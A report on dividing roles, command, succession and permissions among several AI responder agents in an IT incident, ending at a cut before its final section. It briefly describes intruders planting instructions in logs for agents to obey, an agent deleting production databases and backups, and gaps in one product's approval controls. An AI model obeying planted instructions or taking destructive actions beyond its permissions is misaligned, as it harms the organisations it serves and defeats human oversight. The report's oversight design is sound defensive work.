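# Assigning roles and escalation paths in advance when several AI agents respond to one incident

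## What an incident response is, and why several agents need a plan

In computer operations, an incident is a period when a service fails its users or its security requirements, or when there is credible reason to think it is about to. Incident response is the work of detecting the problem, limiting the damage, restoring the service and learning from what happened. For decades, engineers and security analysts did this work with the help of monitoring tools and scripts. Responder agents now do some of it. These are AI systems that carry out a task in the response by choosing what to observe and which tools to call. An organisation that runs several of them needs to decide in advance which agent does what, and when to escalate a decision, which means passing it to someone with more authority or knowledge.

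Engineers who keep services running and security teams define "incident" slightly differently. The engineers count anything that makes a service miss a target, or threatens to, whatever the cause. For security, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), the guide from the US standards institute NIST, uses a statutory definition: an occurrence that jeopardises information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaches law or security policy or threatens to. A bad software release can take a shop offline for an hour without meeting the security definition, and a stolen password can meet it without customers noticing anything.

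### The stages, and what an agent does in each

The number of stages varies by source. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (Zhao, Qian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI systems for running online services, lists detection, triage, localisation, diagnosis, mitigation and learning. The NIST guide has Detect, Respond and Recover, with improvement throughout. Together they give detection, triage, diagnosis, repair or containment, recovery, and review.

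Detection establishes that something is abnormal, when it started, and how severe it is. Language models applied directly to logs or measurements give mixed gains at high cost, according to Zhao and colleagues, and the more practical designs have the model write rules for cheaper detectors or narrow down the evidence those detectors scan. Triage comes next, because one fault can set off alerts in every component that depends on the faulty one. A triage agent groups the alerts, estimates severity, and picks an owner. If it groups them badly, it hides the evidence needed to distinguish between explanations, and the right people hear about the problem late.

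An agent can adapt its diagnosis to the incident, while a fixed program runs the same analysis every time. For example, an agent that sees slow responses can pull the records of individual requests, compare them with the latest deployment, and stop and call a person if the evidence still fits more than one explanation. Zhao and colleagues count a system as agentic if it meets at least two of four criteria: it has an explicit operational goal, keeps a record of hypotheses throughout the investigation, repeatedly chooses what to observe or which tool to use, and decides whether to act, stop or escalate based on new evidence.

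The remaining stages are easy to confuse, and an example in the same survey shows why they should be kept separate. A new release of a payment service keeps objects in a cache that has no size limit. Memory fills up, the program pauses for longer and longer to clear it, payment calls slow down, and the checkout page retries them. The retries add traffic, which slows everything further, until the service misses its target. Restarting a server reduces the delay for a while but does not fix the fault. Rolling back the release removes the cause, but the service has not recovered until response times and the queues of waiting work return to acceptable levels.

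A repair agent acts on the cause, or sometimes just on the symptom to gain time. An agent can then handle recovery by watching the service and confirming that it is back. Containment is the security counterpart of repair, in which an agent isolates a machine or disables an account so that an intruder can do no more harm. However, only two of the 22 language-model systems in the survey's audit had authority to change anything. Review produces something reusable, such as a new test or a corrected procedure. Nelson and colleagues advise against leaving all of the review until the end, because recovery from a security incident now often takes weeks or months and other teams may need the lesson sooner.

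### Why more than one agent

A single agent can take part in every stage, so running several needs a justification. *How Google SREs Use Gemini CLI to Solve Real-World Outages* (Carlesso, 2026) follows one such assistant through a simulated incident, from the first alert to the written review, with a human in the loop.

Permissions are probably the best reason to split the work among several agents. An agent that does everything needs every permission, so a mistake at any stage can reach any system. Zhao and colleagues want read and write access kept separate for the service mesh, the layer that routes traffic between the parts of a large application, because responders can use it both to read evidence and to redirect live traffic. Using two agents with different permissions is a simple way to do this.

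Different problems also require different information and expertise. Judging a suspicious login takes identity records and knowledge of how intruders behave, little of which helps with a memory leak. Separate agents can work at the same time, which matters a lot when a business loses orders every minute of an outage.

Sometimes an organisation ends up with several responders without having chosen to. Nelson and colleagues describe organisations that hire a security firm to detect and respond to incidents on their behalf, while a cloud provider handles incidents in its own infrastructure. The provider may spot an attack first because it sees many customers at once, and it often has privileged access to their systems. They therefore recommend a contract that specifies what the provider may do on its own, such as shutting down a service immediately. Their guide is about companies and their staff,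 but if the provider's first responder is an AI agent, the same clause has to cover the agent.

Google already runs agents alongside its human responders. *AI in SRE*, a white paper by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues on site reliability engineering (the discipline of keeping large services running), attributes this to coding assistants producing software faster than manual operations can absorb it. A separate Google article with the same main title describes agents that handle alerts and a further layer of agents that follow an incident's chats, video calls and documents and consolidate them. Google says this will likely cut the number of alerts its engineers must review, though that is a company's expectation about its own product. A small shop with one product and one release pipeline may well do better with a single agent, since every agent that can act is one more thing that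 can go wrong.

The usual problem in incident response is poor coordination. Google's *Managing Incidents* tells the fictional story of Mary, an engineer whose service is failing in one datacentre after another. She calls a colleague, who calls another colleague, Malcolm. Malcolm has an idea about processor settings and deploys it without telling Mary. The surviving servers restart with his change and fail. Everyone in the story is competent and means well. Google calls what Malcolm did freelancing. Software can do it too, and a race between two automated processes helped cause the Amazon Web Services outage of October 2025.

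### The Incident Command System

Fire services faced this problem long before software companies did, and on a far larger scale. Between 22 September and 4 October 1970, 17 major fires burned half a million acres of southern California, destroyed nearly 700 structures and killed 16 people. Chase (1980), in *FIRESCOPE*, judged the cooperation between federal, state and local services "sound", but the services had no central source of up-to-date facts about the fires, and so no rational way to decide where to send scarce crews. Radio channels were congested, and agencies used different terms and different structures. The U.S. Forest Service's *Incident Command System (ICS)* adds that too many people reported to one supervisor, that lines of authority were unclear, and that probably the worst problem was the lack of clearly stated objectives.

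With research funding from Congress, the Forest Service and its partner agencies in California began developing the Incident Command System (ICS) in 1972 as a standard way to organise a response of any size. According to FIRESCOPE's *Some Highlights of the Evolution of the Incident Command System*, the agencies agreed on common terms and procedures in 1976, used parts of the system on real fires by 1978, and adopted it widely from 1980. Chase concedes that they never reached consensus on several operational details during the research phase, including the communication system, but they did agree on the basic concepts, and that was enough to build on. ICS is now part of the National Incident Management System, the US framework for emergencies of all kinds.

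The incident commander is the one person (or, in this report, system) that sets the aims of the response and directs all responders. Every responder reports to exactly one supervisor. *Lesson 3* of the training course from FEMA, the US emergency agency, calls this unity of command and says it removes the confusion that conflicting instructions cause.

A supervisor can direct only a limited number of people. In incident response doctrine, the optimum is one supervisor to five subordinates. FEMA's *NIMS Management* gives a range of three to seven subordinates, but acknowledges that effective responses frequently need ratios "significantly different" from one to five. FEMA treats the ratio as a guideline and expects it to shift with the type of incident, the task, the hazards and the distances involved.

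Command can change hands during a long incident, but the handover must be explicit. The incoming commander gets a briefing on everything essential, and all personnel are told of the change. A deputy must have the same qualifications as the person they would replace and be ready to take over at any time. When several bodies hold authority over one incident, they can form a unified command, which lets them work together without giving up their own authority. The principle goes back to the California fires. In Chase's account, each agency keeps its legal responsibility, and full command, within its own jurisdiction unless it expressly agrees otherwise.

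Software companies later borrowed the system. Google's *Incident Response* describes two adaptations, Google's own and one by PagerDuty, which sells on-call alerting. Google's version adds the rule that only the operations team modifies the system during an incident, which would have stopped Malcolm. It also treats a handoff, the transfer of a task or of control, as complete only when the receiver has accepted it. The outgoing commander stays on the call until the successor firmly acknowledges the role.

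### What carries over to software agents

Unity of command also applies to AI agents, and may matter more for them than for people. A person who receives two contradictory orders will usually ask someone, but an agent may follow the later one or try to satisfy both without reporting the conflict. The rule is also easier to enforce in software, because a tool can reject any instruction that does not come from the designated source.

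Common terminology helps agents for the same reason it helped fire crews. Suppose one supplier's agent marks an alert "resolved" when the alarm stops, and another supplier's agent takes the word to mean that customers can pay again. The company then publishes a false status update, even though neither agent has malfunctioned. The rule on dispatch also applies to agents. FEMA warns that resources that arrive unrequested overburden the commander, and a monitoring tool that starts a new agent for every alert will have the same effect.

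ICS assumes that a commander has time to give orders, but an agent can read a log, choose a rollback and carry it out within seconds, before an engineer has looked at the incident. Much of what a fire commander would say on the scene must therefore be set in advance as permissions and limits. Agents' speed also makes the one-to-five ratio less reliable, because that ratio describes people supervising people. If five agents each ask for a decision every two minutes, their supervisor has 24 seconds per decision. The same engineer might cope easily with twenty agents that only read, but badly with two that both try to change the database.

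Agents can also be copied. FEMA's idea of accountability includes checking each responder in and out, which works because a firefighter is in one place at a time. A program can start ten copies of a repair agent in a moment, and two of them may each act as if it alone held the repair role. The role therefore has to belong to one identifiable running copy, and the log has to identify each copy. Copying makes it easy to add a deputy, since a duplicate has the same qualifications as the original. But it also has the same weaknesses, so an input that made the original fail will probably make the duplicate fail too.

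This is one case of a wider problem with agents that share an underlying model, which is that they may make the same errors. When a second firefighter agrees that a roof is unsafe, the agreement is useful evidence because the two people trained separately and may be standing in different spots. If two agents each reach a wrong diagnosis with probability *p*, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both are wrong is *p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*). With *p* at 10%, independent agents are both wrong 1% of the time. This rises to 5.5% at a correlation of 0.5 and to 10% at full correlation, where the second agent adds nothing. These numbers are only illustrative. The real correlation depends on the models, the prompts and the evidence the agents see, so an organisation should measure it before treating agreement between two agents as confirmation.

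Finally, ICS depends on people and agencies that can be held accountable. FEMA lists personal responsibility among its accountability principles, and the agencies Chase describes kept their legal duties even under joint command. A software agent has no licence to revoke and no legal standing of its own, and a court cannot order it to pay damages. Responsibility for its actions falls on the organisation that deployed it, the supplier that built it, or the person who authorised the action. An agent may direct other agents, but a human must still be responsible for it, and the plan should name that person before an incident starts.

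### The checkout case

These questions all arise in a hypothetical incident at an online shop. At 02:00, after a new release, customers can no longer complete a purchase. At the same time, a suspicious login appears on the host that runs the checkout. Nobody knows yet whether the two are connected.

| Responder | Task |
| --- | --- |
| Triage agent | Groups the alerts, rates their severity and routes them |
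| Diagnosis agent | Looks for the cause of the checkout failure |
| Repair agent | Restores the checkout |
| Containment agent | Limits what a possible intruder can do |
| Reporting agent | Keeps the record and drafts updates |
| On-call engineer (human) | Answers for the shop's services that night |
| Deputy (human) | Stands ready to replace the on-call engineer |
| Security duty officer (human) | Answers for security decisions that night |

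## Dividing the work and choosing who commands

A plan should start from the tasks, because a list of responders doesn't show the work that none of them does. The shop's list for the checkout starts instead from the people and agents it has. When the shop writes down everything that has to happen that night, it finds that nobody is assigned to establish whether the login was malicious or to decide whether the login and the failed release are connected.

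### From tasks to roles

The procedure is short:

1. List every task, from grouping the first alerts to telling customers that they can pay again.
2. Group the tasks that need the same data and the same permissions.
3. Give each group one owner and one substitute.
4. Name who may reassign the group during the incident.

Grouping the tasks takes the most judgement. One agent can both read the records of failed payments and compare them with the release history, because both tasks use the same data and change nothing. A rollback uses much of that data but also needs permission to change the live service, so a different agent handles it. The containment agent already reads identity records, so it can also investigate the login. The commander decides whether the two events are connected, because the answer depends on what both agents find and neither sees the other's data.

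Work can be split too little or too much. Budichenko warns in the conference slides *AI Agents for Incident Response* that a single agent gets overwhelmed by context and can no longer prioritise. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) show the opposite mistake in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, using a planning test based on Minecraft. To craft one object, one agent looked up the recipe, another checked the inventory and a third did the crafting. The lookup was instantaneous and every agent could already see the inventory, so the third agent could have done the task alone.

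Security teams usually divide work by seniority. *Large Language Models for Security Operations Centers* (Habibzadeh, Fevzi and Ebrahimi Atani, 2025) describes four tiers of analyst: Tier 1 sorts alerts, Tier 2 investigates the harder ones, Tier 3 hunts for hidden threats and handles major incidents, and Tier 4 manages the centre. This division suits people, who gain experience over years, but two agents built on the same model differ only in their instructions and in what they can see and change.

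For the checkout, the procedure gives these roles:

| Role | What its tasks share | Owner | Substitute | Who may reassign it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Command | View of the whole incident; power to direct every responder | On-call engineer | Deputy | The engineer, by handoff; otherwise the succession rule |
| Triage | All alerts; map of which service depends on which | Triage agent | Fixed grouping rules in the monitoring tool | Commander |
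| Diagnosis | Payment records, logs, release history; no changes | Diagnosis agent | Agent on another supplier's model | Commander |
| Repair | Release pipeline and checkout settings | Repair agent | Engineer who shipped the release, with a prepared rollback script | Commander |
| Containment | Login records; controls over hosts and accounts | Containment agent | Security duty officer | Commander, after asking the security duty officer |
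| Security decisions | Duty to judge risk to customers' data | Security duty officer | Next person on the security rota | Head of security |
| Reporting | Incident record; draft status updates | Reporting agent | Template that a script fills from the log | Commander |

The original list had no substitute for the security duty officer, and the shop noticed only because the table has a column for substitutes. None of the substitutes is a copy of the owner, because a copy would have the same weaknesses.

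Agents must not swap tasks among themselves. An agent that can't do its job tells the commander, who reassigns the work. Without this rule, a diagnosis agent that thinks it has found the fault might ask the repair agent directly for a fix, and the agents would again be acting without coordination.

### A human, an agent or a program in command

Salesforce keeps people in command. Donoghue's *How Agentforce Empowered Incident Response Automation to Cut Common Resolution Time* describes the company's Incident Command Deputy, a system of several agents. They collect evidence from the monitoring tools, compare it with past behaviour, form hypotheses and run small checks, such as walking through a customer's steps. The agents then advise a human incident commander and the owners of the affected services. Another part of the system ranks customers by contract, revenue and extent of the damage,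 so people know whom to help first.

Donoghue, who leads incident response there, reports that response time for common Severity 2 incidents fell by about 70 to 80%. The company produced this figure itself and sells the product. The same programme also introduced automatic anomaly detection and automated repair procedures, so the figure can't show how much the division of work contributed. For comparison, TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that average repair time at Krafton, a game publisher, fell from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. The engineer presenting the numbers credited the response platform his company had built, "not some sort of AI magic".

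The argument for a human commander is mostly about judgement. In the talk *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, Palcuie (2026), a reliability engineer at Anthropic, says that language models are very good at reading logs but still confuse correlation with causation when they look for a root cause. A model could easily make that error in the checkout case, because the release and the login happened at about the same time. In *'My Boss Wants Me to Pick an AI SRE Tool'* (Salter, 2026), Beth Adele Long says she would give AI only read access during incidents. She adds that responders have enough to untangle without a bizarre decision carried out at machine speed.

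But people are slow and tired at night. Donoghue describes engineers woken at 3 a.m. who had to work through 10 to 15 tools within minutes. Budichenko goes further, saying that keeping a human in the loop doesn't work because people rubber-stamp what the AI suggests. I read that as an objection to the kind of human command where the engineer only clicks "approve".

 That weakness matters less if the engineer sets the aims and asks the agents for evidence.

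NeuBird AI, which sells agents for running online services, argues for an AI commander. *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow* (Stevens, 2026) reports on NeuBird Incident Command, which the company introduced in December 2026. In this product, an agent commands the response and brings in humans when it needs their judgement. NeuBird's president, Venkat Ramakrishnan, argues that people can no longer keep up, citing some customers who received millions of alerts a day and one that had a chat channel of 900 people just to sort incidents. He also claims that the agent can cut the time to roll out a security patch from a week to seconds.

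These claims come from a vendor, in an interview on a channel that was a paid media partner of the event, and Stevens reports no error rate. Ramakrishnan says customers keep their approvals and gates, but he also says the whole rollout takes "milliseconds to seconds". No person can read and approve a change that fast, so any gate at that speed must be an automatic check.

An AI commander has two other weaknesses. If the agent decides when to call a human, an agent that misreads the incident may also misjudge whether it needs help. Budichenko also warns that an intruder can plant instructions in a log for an investigating agent to read and obey. In the checkout incident, the commander would be reading logs from the host with the suspicious login while giving orders to every other responder.

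Fixed program logic avoids much of this. The program calls the agents in a set order, which text in a log cannot change, and engineers can test every branch beforehand. *Stories from the Factory Floor* describes a similar process at LaunchDarkly, a company that sells tools for controlling software releases. A triage agent investigates each alert and, if it has at least medium confidence that the problem is real, writes a plan and opens a ticket. A validator agent rechecks the evidence and may approve the plan, rewrite it, or reject it and pass it to a human. Once the validator approves, an implementation agent writes the fix and asks the on-call engineer to review it. By the company's own account, alerts become proposed fixes without routine human intervention.

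A program handles only what its writers foresaw. One written for failed releases has no branch for a suspicious login on the same host, so the best it can do is stop and call somebody.

### What experiments on team structure found

*Multi-Agent LLM Orchestration Achieves Deterministic, High-Quality Decision Support for Incident Response* (Drammeh, 2025) seems to strongly support using a program that calls several agents. The study covers 348 trials of one scenario, a login service that fails after a release. A third of the trials are a simulated manual baseline. In another third, a single call to TinyLlama, a very small model with about one billion parameters, had to diagnose the fault, plan a repair and assess the risks. In the rest, a program made three calls to the same model, one for each job, and Drammeh counts each call as an agent. The three-call version gave "actionable" recommendations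 in all 116 trials, and the single call did so in 2 of 115.

However, the prompts differ in content as well as number. The three-call version's planning prompt asks for version numbers and configuration parameters, and its risk prompt names v2.3.0, the last stable version. The single prompt asks for specific commands but does not request version numbers or mention v2.3.0. The scoring rewards version numbers and measures correctness by overlap with a reference answer that contains "v2.3.0". So the study does not separate the effect of using more agents from the effect of more precise prompts. To do that, Drammeh would have to give the single call the same facts and requests, and also run three calls with vague prompts. The three-call scores also had zero variance even though the model's settings allowed random variation, so it is doubtful that the 116 trials are independent evidence.

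Two experiments with a card game test leadership more directly. In *Multi-Agent Collaboration in Incident Response with Large Language Models*, Liu (2024) had teams of five GPT-4o agents play Backdoors & Breaches, a training game for security staff. The team has ten turns to uncover four hidden stages of an attack. Each turn, it picks an investigative procedure and rolls a 20-sided die to see whether the procedure works. Liu tested six team structures, some with a leader and some without, for 20 games each, and each won between 12 and 14. Liu credits clear leadership for some of the best results, but 20 games each are too few to rank the structures. A structure that won 13 could have a true success rate from about 43% to 82%.

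*AutoBnB-RAG* (Liu and Anwar, 2025) tested eight team structures in 30 games each, with a larger deck. Win rates ranged from 20% to 33%, a difference of four games out of 30. The team of generalists under one leader, which had tied for first in the earlier experiment, came last.

Access to information made a larger difference than team structure. The average win rate rose from 27% to 44% when the teams could consult technical web pages, and it reached 54% with synthetic news-style incident reports. Liu and Anwar modelled those reports on the game, so a real company's archive might help less.

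Kim and colleagues ran a much larger comparison, covering 260 combinations of model, task and structure with the same tools, prompts and computing budget. In their independent teams, agents work alone and a final step joins the outputs. Agents in decentralised teams debate with each other, those in centralised teams report to a coordinator that directs them, and hybrid teams add some direct exchange between agents. The table compares each structure with a single agent.

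| Structure | Coordination overhead | Trace-level error amplification | Success at fixing software | Success at sequential planning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 58% | 17.2 | −14.9% | −70.0% |
| Decentralised | 263% | 7.8 | −5.4% | −41.5% |
| Centralised | 285% | 4.4 | −3.1% | −50.3% |
| Hybrid | 515% | 5.1 | −2.1% | −39.1% |

The amplification figures estimate, from the text of the execution records, how much extra work coordination failures cause. An independent team fails only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as many tasks, not 17 times as many. After controlling for the other coordination measures, Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of error amplification on performance.

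The kind of task mattered far more. Centralised teams did 80.8% better than a single agent at financial analysis, where agents could research filings and news in parallel. They did 19.2% worse on a set of command-line tasks that includes system administration and security. That set is probably the closest of the six benchmarks to incident work, though the result rests on only 20 tasks per combination. Teams also tended to lose their advantage once a single agent succeeded more than 45% of the time, and models stronger than those in the study, the newest of which date from 2025, will pass that mark on more tasks. This suggests having several agents search for evidence in parallel during an incident and leaving each repair to one agent.

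The evidence on central hubs conflicts. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) models the spread of an error like an infection. The error grows at first if *βρ* > *δ*, where *β* is the rate at which an agent takes up an error from the agents it hears, *δ* is the rate at which agents drop it, and *ρ* measures how strongly the network connects them. Errors spread quickly in teams with a hub or many connections and more slowly in decentralised ones, but the fitted error level in the decentralised team still ended at 0.98, where 1 is saturation.

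The two results may be compatible. In Kim and colleagues' centralised teams, the coordinator checks the agents' work before combining it, while a hub that only forwards messages spreads every mistake to the whole team. A commander should therefore check a claim against the evidence before basing orders on it.

*From Local Errors to System Failures* (Yu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) helps to decide where checks matter most. The study ran the same questions through six kinds of agent team, with and without an injected error, and compared what each agent received and produced. How far an error spread depended on the team's structure, which agent received the error, and whose output counted as the answer. Giving retrieved evidence to the agent that the study's method singled out raised accuracy by an average of 19 percentage points and used 16% more tokens. These were knowledge and reasoning questions,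 so the numbers won't carry over to outages. The principle of focusing checks on the agent whose errors spread furthest probably does, and in the checkout example that is the triage agent, whose mistakes reach every other responder.

None of these experiments compares a human, an AI agent and a fixed program in command of the same incidents. The shop chooses the on-call engineer because the checkout case depends on a judgement about cause and someone must answer for the result. The engineer is asleep at 02:00, so a fixed program holds command until they accept it. The program starts the triage and diagnosis agents, opens the record and calls the engineer.

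### Succession

A commander can disappear without warning if an engineer's connection drops or an agent hangs. One of Drammeh's single-call trials took about 67 minutes, probably because the model had locked up. A plan needs to specify how the others will notice, who takes over, and what happens if the first commander comes back.

A software commander can send a heartbeat, a short signal at fixed intervals, and the coordinator can treat the commander as lost after three missed signals. But a heartbeat shows only that the program is running, and the model inside it may still be stuck. The coordinator should also check that the commander answers requests for a decision within a time limit. If the limit is too short, the coordinator will replace commanders that are working properly. Drammeh's other single-call trials took about 42 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 17. If those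 times are roughly normally distributed, a coordinator using a 60-second limit would wrongly treat about one healthy run in seven as lost, and one using a two-minute limit almost none. For a human commander, the coordinator can ask for confirmation every ten minutes and treat an unanswered request for a decision as a warning.

The plan lists successors in order. At the checkout, the deputy comes first and takes command only after accepting it. If the deputy doesn't answer within two minutes, the coordinator calls the next engineer on the rota. Meanwhile, the fixed program holds command again, with a narrower task. It blocks new changes, lets the agents keep reading and keeps calling people.

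A commander who stops responding may still be giving orders. For example, the on-call engineer may have lost the connection to the paging system but not to the repair agent. If the deputy then takes over, the incident has two commanders. Distributed databases face the same problem, and their solution works here too. A single shared record holds the commander's name and a term number, which goes up by one at every change of command. Every order includes the commander's term number, and the tools reject any order with an old number. If the engineer reconnects and orders a restart under term 2 after the deputy has taken command under term 3, the tools reject the order. The role can also be a lease that expires unless the commander renews it.

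This works only if the tools themselves check the number and the record accepts one claimant at a time. A responder that can't reach the record must stop making changes, so a network fault can delay the repair. The shop accepts this risk because two responders making conflicting changes to the checkout could prolong the outage much more.

The term number also does not affect work already under way. A rollback that began under the engineer may still be running when the deputy takes over, so the deputy first asks every responder what it is changing. An engineer who returns has to ask the deputy to hand back command.

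## Deciding what each agent may do

The role table gives the containment agent control over hosts and accounts, so it could lock one stolen account or cut the whole checkout off from the network. Permissions set by role are therefore too coarse, and the shop has to review individual actions before an incident, while there is time to argue about them.

### Sorting actions by the harm they can do

For each action, the team asks whether someone can undo it, how many users it would harm if it were wrong, and whether a person could notice and step in before that harm occurred.

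Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks, because reversing a setting does not always reverse its effects. In one case, Azure SRE Agent, Microsoft's agent for running services on its cloud, dealt with a web application that failed its health check because its database server no longer accepted public connections. After a person approved the fix with a click, the agent turned public access back on and added a firewall rule. Turning public access off again takes seconds, but it does not recover data that a stranger copied in the meantime. This matters a lot at the checkout, where someone may already have broken in.

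The shop uses four permissions. If an action is forbidden, the agent has no means of carrying it out, and a human does it by hand if it is needed. An action that needs approval waits at an approval gate until a named human allows it. With notice, the agent acts at once and tells the commander what it did and how to reverse it. An allowed action only leaves an entry in the log. To assign them, the shop goes down this list and stops at the first rule that fits:

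1. Forbid any action that destroys data or evidence nobody can recreate.
2. Require approval for an action that could harm many users before anyone can step in, or whose effects nobody can fully reverse.
3. Allow any other change to a live system with notice.
4. Allow everything that leaves live systems as they are.

| Action | Agent | Can someone reverse it? | Who suffers if it is wrong | How soon | Permission |
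| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Read payment records and logs | Diagnosis | Nothing to reverse | Nobody, within a query limit | – | Allowed |
| Draft a status update | Reporting | Yes | Nobody | – | Allowed |
| Start a second checkout server | Repair | Yes | Nobody, but it costs money | Hours | Allowed with notice |
| Lock the staff account behind the login | Containment | Yes | One employee | By morning | Allowed with notice |
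| Roll back the release | Repair | Yes, unless the release changed the database | All shoppers | Minutes | After approval by the commander |
| Cut the checkout host off from the network | Containment | The connection, but not the lost orders | All shoppers | Seconds | After approval by the security duty officer |
| Publish a status update | Reporting | Only with a correction | Everyone who reads it | Seconds | After approval by the commander |
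| Wipe and rebuild the checkout host | Repair | No, the traces of the login are gone | All shoppers | Minutes | Forbidden |

The permissions in the table depend on every change having a prepared undo action. They also depend on reading being safe, which is only roughly true. A broad search can slow down a database that is already overloaded, and payment records contain customers' data. The diagnosis agent therefore has a limit on its queries and no access to card numbers.

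GitLab's *Agent tool governance* describes a simpler scheme, which divides an agent's tools into those that read, write and delete, and lets administrators allow each tool, require approval for it or block it. This takes much less work and may be enough for a small team. But locking an account and isolating the checkout host are both writes, and the shop wants different permissions for them.

### Enforcing the table outside the model

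Writing "never delete backups" in an agent's prompt does not take away its ability to delete them. The model may misread the instruction, or an intruder may plant a competing one in a log. TechTarget's *AgenticOps for infrastructure faces a deterministic dilemma* mentions a recent case in which an AI agent deleted production databases and their backups. An agent without credentials for the backups could not have deleted them.

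Zhao and colleagues therefore put a broker, an ordinary program, between the agent and the systems it works on. When the agent requests an action, the broker checks the parameters, applies the policy, removes secrets and records the request before passing anything on. The model cannot see credentials or general-purpose command lines. Microsoft follows a similar principle in Azure SRE Agent, whose reasoning engine and tools run in separate computing environments, according to the company's *Security overview*.

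Each role then gets its own credentials. In Microsoft's *Agent Permissions*, an agent has its own identity, which can't access anything until an administrator assigns it resources at either "Reader" or "Privileged" level. These labels need checking, because even a Reader agent can close alerts and change monitoring settings across the customer's whole subscription. If the shop's diagnosis agent had these rights, it could close the alert about the suspicious login while everybody thought the agent was read-only.

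Write credentials should start when the incident opens and expire when it closes. A Reader agent that needs to change something can ask to borrow an administrator's permissions for one task, then return to its own. In what Microsoft calls a deep investigation, the borrowed permissions cover every operation in the task, so one click can authorise more than the command shown on the screen. The shop's write credentials last 30 minutes. The commander can renew them, and they end when the incident closes, so an agent that somebody forgot to shut down can't change anything the next day.

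Restricted tools limit what an agent can do with valid credentials. The shop's repair agent, for example, gets a tool that can only roll the checkout back to one of the last three releases. Zhao and colleagues expect progress to come from collections of such narrow, reversible actions, each with conditions that a machine can check. A narrow tool is useless against a fault nobody foresaw, so a human has to take over. Microsoft's *Execute mitigations* instead lets the agent take any action that an engineer could carry out from the Azure command line.

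Caps on how many actions an agent can take, and how quickly, limit the damage it can do when it is confidently wrong. Suppose the containment agent needs two seconds to lock an account and a person needs 20 minutes to notice a mistake. The agent could lock 600 accounts before the person notices, but only three if it is limited to three an hour. The broker must count actions per role, not per running copy, or ten copies of the agent would have ten times the allowance.

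A product's controls can interact in ways that undo the plan, and Azure SRE Agent has several examples:

- In Review mode, where the agent waits for approval, Microsoft's *Run Modes* applies the wait only to operations on cloud infrastructure. Emails and chat posts go out without it, so the reporting agent could publish its update.
- Administrators can add a rule that a tool must ask first, but under Microsoft's *Tool Access Policies*, the system approves such requests automatically when the agent is in Autonomous mode.
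- An agent that another agent started can't pause to ask for approval at all, according to Microsoft's *Agent Hooks*. A check that should send the rollback to the engineer would just block it.

All of this is documented, but an engineer who sets one control at a time could easily miss it. The shop should try all eight actions with the real credentials, including the one that must fail.

### Who may widen a permission, and who may stop the agents

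Some incidents will not fit the table. An engineer who has to approve the same harmless restart of a background job for the fifth time may reasonably want to let the agent do it without approval for an hour. The plan has to specify who can grant that permission.

In Azure SRE Agent, any user can add a rule that allows a tool within one conversation, and the tool then runs without approval even in Review mode. Only administrators may approve a proposed action, so a user who can't approve a restart could apparently exempt it from approval. Only administrators can forbid a tool outright, and only they can override that ban, using a script that checks each tool call. The system logs every such override.

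*Read-Only Is a Trust Level, Not a Feeling*, a blog article from the authorisation vendor Permit.io, argues that changing what the policy permits should require stronger proof than a person clicking a prompt, such as a particular role, a fresh login and a sufficiently severe incident. In the shop's simpler version, only the commander can widen a permission, for a named action on a named system and for at most an hour. Containment actions also need the security duty officer's consent. The commander confirms the change through their own login, because a message in the incident chat could come from the intruder. No agent can widen its own permissions or another agent's, and neither can the fixed program that holds command until the engineer accepts it. Forbidden actions stay forbidden until the incident is over.

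A stop order makes agents immediately stop changing systems. At the shop, any human responder may issue one, even a junior engineer with only a bad feeling, but only the commander may lift it. A needless stop delays the response by a few minutes, but having to find someone senior first could take just as long while the damage spreads. A monitoring rule can also trigger a stop order, for example when the error rate doubles within two minutes of a change.

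The stop order must work by withdrawing the agents' write credentials. A message telling the agents to stop works only if each model reads and obeys it, possibly halfway through a long chain of commands. When the broker withdraws all write credentials, the agents can still read, but their next attempt to make a change fails. A change already running may be left half finished, so the commander has to check each one before lifting the order. Because a full stop also halts containment, which is what an intruder would want, the shop's order can stop a single role instead.

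Turning off a setting may not stop everything an agent is doing. In Azure SRE Agent, turning off a response plan only stops the system from matching incidents to that plan, according to Microsoft's *Incident Response Plans*. *Response plan*, a guide to the same product, notes that investigations already under way continue to completion even if the plan is deleted.

### What researchers test and what companies report

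Zhao and colleagues' audit of 22 language-model systems roughly shows how much authority researchers have tested. They grade each system by the strongest thing it did in its evaluation without a new human decision. Fourteen systems gave advice, and six chose their own queries but changed nothing. None carried out changes that a human had approved one by one. Two made changes on their own within set limits.

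One of those two, Nissist, works from troubleshooting guides, executing the steps its tools support and passing the rest to the on-call engineer. It was evaluated in a user study with 20 engineers and five incidents. The other, STRATUS, separates its read-only agents from a repair agent that can roll back its own changes, and its developers tested it on simulated cloud faults. Neither has a controlled comparison from production. The best production evidence in the survey is for Narya, an older system without a language model that acts on predicted failures of virtual machines. Its developers were able to measure outcomes over 15 months because the system chooses from a short list of safe actions.

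Companies report much more autonomy. In May 2026, Bob Laliberte of theCUBE Research surveyed 330 IT professionals about how they use AI in decisions about their networks. TechTarget gives the results:

| Use of AI in networking decisions | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Alerts only | 1.2% |
| Recommendations only | 10% |
| Recommendations, with automation that a person triggers | 60% |
| Autonomous actions | 28.5% |

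Laliberte says his earlier surveys usually found about 20% at alerts, 60% at recommendations and 20% at autonomous actions. The share at plain recommendations may have fallen partly because the newer survey has a separate answer for automation that a person triggers, which the older split he describes lacks. The modest rise in autonomous actions is easier to believe.

The audit and the survey can both be right. The audit counts each system once, however many companies use it, while the survey counts people. Zhao and colleagues included only work with a described method and an evaluation or design framework, and they excluded marketing claims. These criteria rule out many of the commercial products that Laliberte's respondents probably use. The audit also recorded what each system did in a test, while the respondents described their own practice. A respondent whose company lets AI reroute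 traffic around one failed link could truthfully answer "autonomous". "AI" in a network may also mean an older statistical model that has done the same narrow job for years.

Sixty per cent of survey respondents have a person trigger the automation, which is close to the only level of autonomy where the audit found no systems. The arrangement that most companies say they use, and that the shop wants for its rollback, therefore has the least published evidence about how well it works. Neither the survey nor the audit shows that autonomy gives good results. In the survey, 59.7% named trust, or the time needed to validate the technology, as the biggest barrier to autonomous action.

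### Should agents be able to change anything during an incident?

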